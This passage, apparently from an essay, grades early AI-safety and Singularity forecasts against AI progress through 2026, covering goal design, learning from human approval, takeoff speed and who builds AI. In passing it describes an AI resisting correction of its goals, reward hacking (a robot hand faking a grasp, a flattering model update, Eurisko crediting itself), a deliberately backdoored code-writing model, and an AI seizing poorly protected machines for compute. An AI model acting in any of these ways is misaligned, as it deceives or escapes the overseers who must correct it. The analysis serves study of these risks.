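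Yudkowsky had imagined something very similar in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that a fast enough AI could run an evolutionary tournament with "atomically intelligent mutations", in which thought went into every change. He predicted well how such a system would work, but he underrated its usefulness. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything bigger than a quicksort, a standard sorting routine of a few dozen lines at most, but AlphaEvolve can modify programs of several hundred lines. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the AIs of 2025 were not yet mature, so this part of his prediction is still open.

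Random changes to weights have proved useful in a smaller role. In 2025 researchers at Cognizant fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by trying only about thirty random variations of the weights at each step. This probably works because the hardest learning happens in pretraining, after which relatively few directions of change to the weights still matter. Neither example supports de Garis's plan, since gradient descent produced the language model in both.

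### Goals by design

Yudkowsky also objected that evolution keeps only what its tests measure. If programmers bred AIs for skill at chess, he argued, the AIs would acquire an instinct to protect pawns but none to protect their own memory. Whatever goals they started with would shrink to winning at chess. The objection applies to any method that improves a score, including gradient descent. He therefore wanted programmers to design an AI's goals deliberately.

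*Creating Friendly AI* proposed a single top-level goal, Friendliness, which roughly meant benefiting people and not harming them. Every other goal would get its value from a prediction that it led to Friendliness. The AI would improve itself, for example, only because a better AI could do more good. If it discovered that an action no longer served Friendliness, that action would lose its value.

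The harder problem was that programmers might describe Friendliness wrongly and want to correct it later. Suppose an AI has three goals, is certain of all of them, and learns that its programmers plan to delete one. It predicts that a future version will pursue all three goals if it resists and only two if it gives in, so by its present standards it should resist.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its goals as uncertain hypotheses and what the programmers told it as evidence. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is unfriendly and the programmers warn the AI in 9,000, while the action is Friendly and they warn it by mistake in only 9. A warning therefore raises the probability that the action is unfriendly from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9%. The AI should welcome correction as useful evidence. Yudkowsky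 warned that a careless version would fail, because the AI might come to value whatever signal changed its goals rather than what the signal was about.

Nobody built this goal system. He expected programmers to lay out an AI's goals explicitly and to be able to trace how each depended on the others, and that prediction failed. No one has found a part of a language model that contains its top-level goal. But his question of why a capable machine would accept correction is still important. He argued that an AI that is certain about its goals has a reason to resist correction, and that argument does not depend on how people build the AI.

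### Hibbard's happy machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines to learn their values. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

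Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested that it value each person as a mother values each of her children. He also wanted the machines to have no values that served their own interests.

Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 list in May 2003 that a drug could satisfy such a machine, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He also warned that the plan would seem to work until the machine was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that linked happiness to family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He compared it to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

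In a later version of the objection, the machine covered the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

In his 2008 essay "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky answered that a machine can tell two things apart without sorting them the way a person would want. He retold a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did perfectly on the researchers' photographs and no better than chance on the Pentagon's. All the researchers' pictures of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Training examples always fit many possible rules. A machine that had seen only real smiles, frowns, cats and boats would have no example showing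 that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile. Even if it learned exactly what a human smile was, it might wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard eventually gave up his plan for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the AI would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong. Yudkowsky had described much the same failure in June 2001, in an imagined conversation where an AI learns that its programmer's satisfaction matters and offers to rewire his brain.

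### Training on human judgement

Current developers use a method with the same two stages as Hibbard's. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The main difference from Hibbard's plan is that people judge the answers, whereas his machines would have watched people's faces.

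This works well enough to be useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Hibbard was also right that machines would learn to recognise human expressions well, and a current model that accepts images can easily tell a smiley face from a photograph of a person.

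But the method also produces small versions of the failure that Yudkowsky described. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

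Hibbard predicted that machines would learn values from human reactions rather than obey fixed laws, and he was partly right. Developers train models on human reactions, but they also use written principles. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then compares pairs of answers by the same principles to supply the training signal. In its current constitution for Claude, a much longer document from January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for its guidance and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight.

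Hibbard compared laws for robots to the hand-written rules of an expert system and thought neither would work. He didn't foresee that a machine might first learn from a vast amount of text how people interpret general instructions. The principles used to train language models look more like the statements that Yudkowsky's programmers would have typed in, but they work differently. Each statement in his design would have changed a probability in a goal system that people could read. The principles influence how training changes a model's weights, and nobody can directly check what the model has learned from them.

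Yudkowsky's objection held on a small scale, since training on human approval sometimes rewards the appearance of success. His larger claim, that a machine trained this way would behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong, is still open. It assumes that the machine would keep pursuing its reward after training. But developers use the reward only to adjust the model's weights, and the model could end up with quite different aims, better or worse.

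### The warning about opaque methods

In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that people might build AI by piling up working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, and still believe it was friendly. The published chapter (2008) applied this warning to particular methods. He wrote that users could not see how a neural network reached its decisions, and that the people who had spent decades improving the networks had not been thinking about safety. Evolved programs did what the programmer asked in the circumstances tested, but might also do something else. In what he called the nightmare scenario, these methods would become powerful and publicly available, and nobody could use them to make a friendly AI "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch".

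This was a warning about what might happen rather than a firm forecast, but events could have contradicted it. Hand-designed systems that people could read might have become the most capable, as Yudkowsky had hoped, or researchers might have learned to understand neural networks before the networks became powerful. Neither happened, so the central part of the warning held. Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously when he had so little faith in neural networks, though de Garis had already accepted in 1996 that his own method would produce black boxes.

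Testing is a poor substitute for understanding. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, especially in the largest models. A developer who had tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers put the flaw there on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that such flaws arise by themselves, but it fits Yudkowsky's remark about programs that behave as asked only in the circumstances tested.

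The claim that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque" is less secure. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to separate the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of patterns, called features, many of which represented a single recognisable concept. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

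Such findings make the problem look more manageable, but they did not let a developer read a model's weights and rule out a hidden habit like the one in the code-writing experiment. The researchers thought they had found only a small part of the concepts the model had learned. Knowing what each feature stands for also isn't enough to predict what the features will do together in a new situation, just as knowing what every transistor does isn't enough to find a mistake in a tax program.

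The warning was partly right. Opaque methods did become powerful before anyone could show that they were safe, but it is still unclear whether researchers must start again with different methods.

A hand-written AI might not have been safe either. *Creating Friendly AI* quotes Lenat's account of a rule that Eurisko, his hand-written program, invented. Whenever Eurisko made a promising discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, and it quickly earned nearly the highest possible score. But people could read the program, and Lenat's team was able to watch the rule at work until they understood the trick, then protect a small part of the code from changes.

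## How fast it would improve itself

Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb, but Lenat always had to steer it and throw out its bad ideas. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected some later program to become able to keep improving itself without help. They thought it might then go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People came to call this transition a hard takeoff if it took days or weeks, and a soft takeoff if it took years or decades.

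### The case for a hard takeoff

The basic argument goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the idea, notes that Good took for granted that each new machine could repeat the step.

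Vinge also compared human thought with natural selection. Animals adapt to new problems through natural selection, which takes many generations. People can imagine what would happen and reject bad ideas without acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that faster and better minds would bring another change as large. The comparison makes a big speed-up plausible, but it doesn't show whether the change would take days or decades.

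In September 1998 Hanson asked Yudkowsky on the Extropians list what he could base his estimates on, if not on how intelligence had grown in the past. Yudkowsky answered that analogies were little use because nature contains no mind that redesigns itself, and that he was relying on his own design. His main argument was that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to find the next gain or doesn't. He therefore expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only when people worked on the AI or gave it more computing power.

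In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays the same, from strong self-improvement, in which the gains make the improver more intelligent. Human progress is mostly of the weak kind. Human brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years, but knowledge has grown faster and faster because what people already know helps them learn more. In the strong kind, a seed AI that gave itself a better memory would have that memory when it looked for the next change. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the size of one domino matters less than whether it knocks over the next.

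He was more careful here than in his emails. He expected programmers to do nearly all the work at first, because a stupid AI would be bad at improving anything, including itself. He called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also admitted that nobody knew how intelligent an AI would have to be to keep improving itself without programmers, or how fast it would then improve.

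### Hanson, Moravec and Kurzweil

Hanson thought people had plenty of experience with intelligence improving itself. He wrote in the 1998 exchange that people are, by a six-year-old's standard, vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, because they know and can do so much more. He drew three lessons from that history. People try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being cleverer later. The whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. Large improvements are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated machine should find a long run of large, easy improvements in its own design.

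In 2000 Hanson fitted a series of growth rates to two million years of economic history, and found that farming and then industry had each made the economy grow about a hundred times faster. He thought this weakly suggested that within a century the economy might start to double in days rather than years. But he expected the speed-up to spread across the economy, and saw no good reason to think one machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

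Moravec expected slow progress up to human-level intelligence and fast progress after it. He expected the slow start because he tied ability to hardware. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he predicted robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. In the same year, he wrote simple equations for what would happen when computers did the research. While people did it, knowledge grew steadily, and computer speed *V* rose exponentially with knowledge, as in Moore's law. If knowledge instead grew in proportion to *V*, then *V* would grow at a rate proportional to *V*² and reach infinity in a finite time.

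Kurzweil thought this feedback had always existed, since people use their latest tools to build the next ones. By his count, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. Continuing that trend, he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Even so, he expected sixteen years to pass between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He saw AI as continuing a long-running trend, whereas Yudkowsky expected AI to break from it.

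### One equation for the dispute

A simple equation shows what they disagreed about. Let *I* be an AI's ability to do AI research. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*p*

The constant *k* sets the pace at the start. The exponent *p* determines how much further ability helps: doubling *I* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*p*, which is about 1.4 if *p* is 0.5, 2 if *p* is 1, and 2.8 if *p* is 1.5. If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, it grows like this:

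| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | unbounded |

Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, so the last entry means that some limit must make the equation inaccurate before the end of the fourth year. The first row may matter more in practice, because the three curves differ by less than 15% after a year, and someone measuring early progress could hardly tell a gentle takeoff from an explosive one.

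A hard takeoff needs a high *k* as well as a high *p*. With *p* at 1.5, the explosion would take forty years to arrive if *k* were 0.05 instead of 0.5.

The equation also shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement must either sustain itself or stop. With *p* at 0.5, the AI's ability grows by a smaller percentage each year but neither stalls nor explodes, and it quadruples in four years. A wide range of values below 1 will produce a steady, manageable rise if *k* is moderate, whereas Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that only a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns would produce a gentle takeoff.

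Economists' models of research suggest what *p* depends on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes one in which AI systems do the research and become more efficient, so that a fixed number of chips can run more of them. One number, λ, measures how well extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. Another, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

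*p* = 1 + λ − β

With λ at 0.5, the table's three columns correspond to β values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Hanson's point about easy wins is a claim that β is large. Yudkowsky, in effect, expected better researchers to more than make up for the growing difficulty.

The model leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. If developers need three months to train each new system, four years contain only sixteen rounds. Even if every system were twice as good as the last, the final one would be 65,536 times as good as the one they started with, an enormous but finite gain. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, growth can become unbounded in a finite time only if the length of the rounds approaches zero.

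This matters more for neural networks than for the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined. A program that rewrites its own code can run the new version at once, but a human or AI researcher with an idea for training a better neural network has to train one to test the idea, which takes chips and time.

### Stages of self-improvement

The 2002 paper includes a scale for how much of its own development an AI does. Yudkowsky described four stages in detail and only indicated what would follow.

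| Stage | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical speed-ups, like those of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions |
| 2 | Improvements to a few components, too small to speed up the project much |
| 3 | A significant share of the work, while nearly all progress still depends on the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | The same kinds of improvement as the programmers make, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |
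| Later | As much as the programmers, then more, and finally continued progress without them |

By 2022 AI had reached the second stage. That year DeepMind used a neural network to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the main operation in training, but people still did almost everything else.

The best evidence about late 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview about fifteen employees and examine data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

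These figures are uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main index gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

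Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This fits METR's guesses, since 80% of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Without AI, progress would then be running at about 1.15 times the old rate instead of twice that rate, so AI would account for roughly two-fifths of current progress.

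Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work must speed up about tenfold for overall progress to become twice as fast. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic discoveries must arrive two to three times as fast. Discoveries also depend on experiments. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power doesn't change, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. Doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

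Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is close. Such self-reports deserve some suspicion, because in a METR experiment from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

Cotra's square root is also a choice rather than a measurement. It assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If labour can't, the limit is much stricter. For example, if writing code took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double the researcher's output. This may not matter much over the next year or so, since *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further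 acceleration.

Anthropic in late 2026 fits somewhere between the third and fourth stages. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, which is a significant share of the work. The figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) points towards the fourth stage, since leading research involves more than carrying out someone else's idea. But Claude did not lead the other three-quarters of the work. If AI mostly helps people test their own ideas faster, even a large speed-up would be consistent with the third stage.

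Yudkowsky's order of stages has held so far, and he was right that self-improvement would contribute little until the AI was already quite intelligent. He did not foresee that an AI like Claude would help people build and train its successor instead of rewriting itself as it works. Gradient descent, which does the learning, works the same way throughout a training run, so in the 2002 paper's terms a single run is weak self-improvement at best. The process becomes strong self-improvement only when one model helps to produce a better one.

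### Programming as AI's natural domain

AI reached these stages mainly by becoming good at programming, as Yudkowsky predicted in *The Plan to Singularity*. He called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". People evolved a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter placing every dot separately. He wanted the first commercial AI to be a debugger that made software cheaper to write, and he expected the savings to pay for a new industry.

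By 2002 he had worked this into his theory of self-improvement. Programmers would give the AI a "codic modality", a sense for code that would work the way sight does for people. An AI with this sense might become a better programmer than any human before it matched human intelligence in general.

The prediction held. Programming became one of the first large markets for language models, and it is one of the things they do best. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were forecasting when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Few people in 1999 would have expected AI to transform programming before jobs such as driving or housework.

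The route was quite different, however, because nobody built a sense for code. In 2021 OpenAI took a language model of the same kind as GPT-3 and trained it further on 159 gigabytes of Python programs that people had posted online. The model processed these programs as text, one token after another, and so learned from human programmers, whom Yudkowsky considered badly equipped for the work. It solved 29% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

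Automatic checking helped too. A computer can run a program and test the result in seconds, so developers can use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of programming tasks without paying people to judge every answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how much AI's ability now depends on this. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the tasks needed few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be much shorter, taking a person roughly hours or days.

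Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wrote in 2002 that a young AI would have to work on small parts of itself, using "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". He thought this limit would apply only while the AI was weak, but it has lasted longer than that. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers only well-specified tasks for much the same reason.

### Would AI stay in the human range?

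Yudkowsky also argued in the 2002 paper that "human-equivalent" AI would not last long. Humans, he wrote, are the first species clever enough to study the question, so there is no reason to think that intelligence has a natural limit at our level. He thought it would be far too great a coincidence if everything that could improve an AI stopped working just as it reached that level. He allowed that AI somewhat below human level might last, as might AI above it.

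Game-playing programs show a problem with the argument. A computer first won a tournament game of chess against a person in 1967, and thirty years passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. It took that long because the range from a weak club player to the world champion was very wide compared with how fast the programs improved, not because anything blocked progress at the human level. Yudkowsky tended to treat differences between people as tiny beside the difference between a human and an amoeba. That may be true of brains, but a machine could still take a long time to cross the human range in a particular skill.

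Language models crossed some parts of the human range much faster. In 2020 GPT-3 usually failed to add two five-digit numbers, and five years later similar models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Over the same period they improved far more slowly at handling objects and at working for weeks without losing track of the task. A single date for when AI entered or left the human range would therefore mean very little.

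This unevenness also confirms Yudkowsky's claim, in the same passage, that there was no reason to expect an AI with a human balance of abilities, because computers and brains have such different strengths. An AI that can prove a difficult theorem may still fail at something a child finds easy, and no system has ever been exactly as good as people at everything.

The prediction was partly right. AI did not develop a human-like profile, but whether it will pass quickly through the human range is still open. Yudkowsky never said how long an "extended period" would be. The six years since GPT-3 are long compared with a few weeks but very short compared with the history of our species.

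### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008, in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Much of the debate concerned speed, though they also argued about whether a small team could overtake the rest of the world.

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set up a laboratory to build tools that would help its own staff build better tools. Hanson asked why, if such feedback were enough, Engelbart's team had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the tools improved only a small part of the process. A better text editor makes typing faster, but it doesn't make the person typing any more intelligent, so most of the process still depended on unchanged human brains.

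This was a good answer, and it applies well to the early AI coding tools. It also implies that the effect should grow as AI takes over more of the thinking. The speed-up at Anthropic, if METR is right about its cause, is some evidence for that.

They disagreed more deeply about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, apart from size, but only humans build cities. He took this as weak evidence that a few final changes to a design could produce a huge jump in ability. Hanson gave more weight to all the particular things a mind knows. He thought a machine might need an enormous stock of knowledge before it could learn easily, and that gathering it would take a long time. He therefore admired Cyc, but Yudkowsky said he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

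Hanson was right that content matters, since nobody has matched GPT-3's general ability without a huge amount of human writing. He was wrong about Cyc, because a general learning process could absorb the content from ordinary text. Yudkowsky was right that one such process could work for almost every subject, though it was far simpler than he had expected.

Yudkowsky still suspected, as he had in 2001, that a medium-sized cluster of computers would be enough for a general AI, and that the AI could think much faster than a person. This was a good guess about running a finished model but badly wrong about training one. A single server with eight chips can run many capable language models and produce text faster than anyone could type it.

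That difference affects how hard a takeoff could be. Yudkowsky described a "resource bonanza", in which a slowly improving AI suddenly got thousands of times more computing power, by renting it or by taking over poorly protected machines on the internet, and then improved much faster without any new ideas. But developers have already spent years buying as many chips as they can, and their models use them from the start. An AI could not easily get thousands of times more chips, though it might still find much better algorithms for the ones it has.

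A reader in the comments made perhaps the best forecast in the exchange, one that describes the situation in 2026 fairly well. He expected the code of a working AI to be fairly short and already well optimised by its programmers. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own brains. So it might not be able to improve itself directly, though it could build a better successor.

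Yudkowsky and Hanson each later found support for their own side. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played Go against itself. After three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple, general design could pass through the whole range of human ability in days without learning from human games. Hanson replied that one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. In 2018 he pointed out that citations in machine learning were no more concentrated on a few papers than in other fields, as one would expect if progress came in many small pieces.

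In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had fit his view better than Hanson's. He was debating the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also expected fairly smooth progress and challenged him to bet on almost anything in the near future. They eventually settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI reached gold-medal level five months before the deadline. The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because he also thought it unlikely. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came in a sudden jump.

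Hanson was somewhat closer to right about how AI would reach its present level, which took years of work by thousands of people, a great deal of human knowledge and steadily growing budgets. But he also expected brain emulations to arrive first and did not expect one general method to work well in so many subjects, so neither man could have used his theory in 2008 to describe AI in 2026.

### Refuted and open

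The Plan described a seed AI that would redesign itself until it surpassed people, but this path failed. AI instead rose from far below human level because people kept finding better methods and training bigger models. AI's own contribution has become large enough to show clearly in the overall rate of progress only in the last year or so.

Moravec's prediction that robots would match the intelligence of successively smarter animals also failed. He expected them to reach the level of a mouse in 2020. That year, GPT-3 could write an essay, but no robot could move around an unfamiliar house as well as a mouse can.

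Yudkowsky's prediction of snaps and bottlenecks is harder to grade. In his 1998 email, he made an exception for slow progress due to people's work and added computing power. Measured progress from 2012 to 2025 was mostly steady and fits that exception, so it doesn't refute the prediction. He also allowed that a snap might be slow enough to watch. Because of these exceptions, the prediction can be tested only once AI does most of the research itself.

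Lifland and colleagues define the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect AI to reach it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they are right, the takeoff will last months, which puts it between a hard takeoff and a soft one.

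Their forecasts have changed a great deal, though. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

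The values of *p* and *k* beyond human level are still unknown, so Vinge's runaway, Kurzweil's sixteen years and Hanson's economy-wide boom all remain open. If *p* were exactly 1, ability would keep growing by the same percentage each year, so METR's finding that progress has sped up is consistent with a *p* above 1 but doesn't establish it. METR measured about a year at one company, while *p* describes how ability affects research over a long period. During that year AI was taking over tasks that people used to do, and a speed-up from handing over those tasks could fade once none were left. The measurements may also get worse when they matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

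## Who would build it, and whether it would be contained

The speed of self-improvement also affects who builds the first general AI. A hard takeoff could let a handful of people overtake the world before anyone noticed them. A soft takeoff would give rivals time to copy each other, and the winner would probably need a lot of money. Yudkowsky made both predictions, a small group and a well-funded builder, within about a year of each other.

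### An industry or a basement

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky thought a private effort would be too slow and that "it'll take an industry". He argued that a team working alone would use up its money writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. His plan followed the model of the Web, with small teams writing the open-source core software and the rest of the world supplying the content. He reasoned that bright ideas would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas a closed project would have to pay for each one.

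He also guessed at budgets, warning that even their order of magnitude might be wrong. With $100,000 to $1 million, the Singularity Institute could run one or two projects. About $10 million would pay for full development teams. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity".

By April 2001 he expected a private research team to design the seed AI, and thought starting an industry might be unnecessary. He kept that older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now believed.

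The last step of the Plan already suited a small team. Once the AI looked able to reach superintelligence, the institute would run it on its own computers or quietly rent better ones for a few days, at a cost of "a couple of million bucks". It would announce the result early only if the AI stalled at human level, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

*Tracing the steps*, an essay on the subject, attributes the later name for this picture, "a brain in a box in a basement", to Yudkowsky. He defended it against Hanson in a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights into intelligence: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He thought a few very able people could find them if their funders left them alone. He added, to laughter, that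 the Singularity Institute planned to keep its own best insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

Hanson compared the basement to a James Bond villain's island, where a few people in matching jumpsuits invent a whole set of technologies that the rest of the world lacks. He said this doesn't happen because, as he had argued in 1998, most progress comes from many small improvements. The first farmers and the first industrial towns gained an advantage, but their neighbours traded with and copied them. Hanson still gave the basement a small chance and was happy for Yudkowsky to work on it.

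An audience member suggested that the approach to general AI would probably be gradual, because people have economic and social reasons to release partial results and imperfect products. Yudkowsky replied that his team was "not planning to have any windows in the basement".

He was not certain who would build the first general AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that the work did not have to happen at MIRI. But he had little hope of approaching an unknown project thirty years later with a set of results that would make its AI safe.

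### The builders in 2026

The prediction that a small private team would build the first general AI was wrong. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors in 2020, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is about forty times the largest budget in the Plan.

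No builder has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked them first and second. Google also has a model at about this level, Meta and Microsoft are developing their own, and several Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only some months behind.

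Yudkowsky's estimate of ten insights has held up better than his conclusion. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house. The AlexNet paper had three authors, and the transformer paper had eight. A list of the ideas behind a modern language model, such as backpropagation, attention and learning from human preferences, might well come to around ten. But a small team that understood all of them in 2026 would still need the chips, the data and the staff to keep a very large training run going. Yudkowsky had assumed that the remaining costs would be modest once a team had the insights.

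DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a few hundred staff, comes closest to supporting the prediction that a small team would build the first general AI. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, and the model was competitive with some of the best American ones. That figure is close to the Plan's rental budget, but it leaves out the earlier experiments and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. DeepSeek could do the run this cheaply because it built on a decade of published research and an existing industry.

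Published research and staff moves also count in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky had argued in the debate that AI projects were like separate species, since each rewrote its own code and borrowed little from the others. That soon stopped being true. OpenAI built its first GPT model on Google's transformer in 2018. All eight authors of the transformer paper eventually left Google, and one of them, Kaiser, went to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Hanson had described this kind of leak, saying that companies settle near one another and accept that departing staff will take secrets with them because they gain from other companies' leaks.

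Secrecy has since grown. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training methods. So far secrecy has not given any company a lasting lead, though a company whose AI did most of its research might benefit less from its competitors' work. It is therefore still unclear whether one builder will pull far ahead. If one does, it will be a company with thousands of employees and several data centres.

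The Plan originally predicted, correctly, that general AI would take an industry to build. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the forecast because he had a sensible reason for it and made it when almost nobody was selling AI to the public. He then gave it up, which counts against his record.

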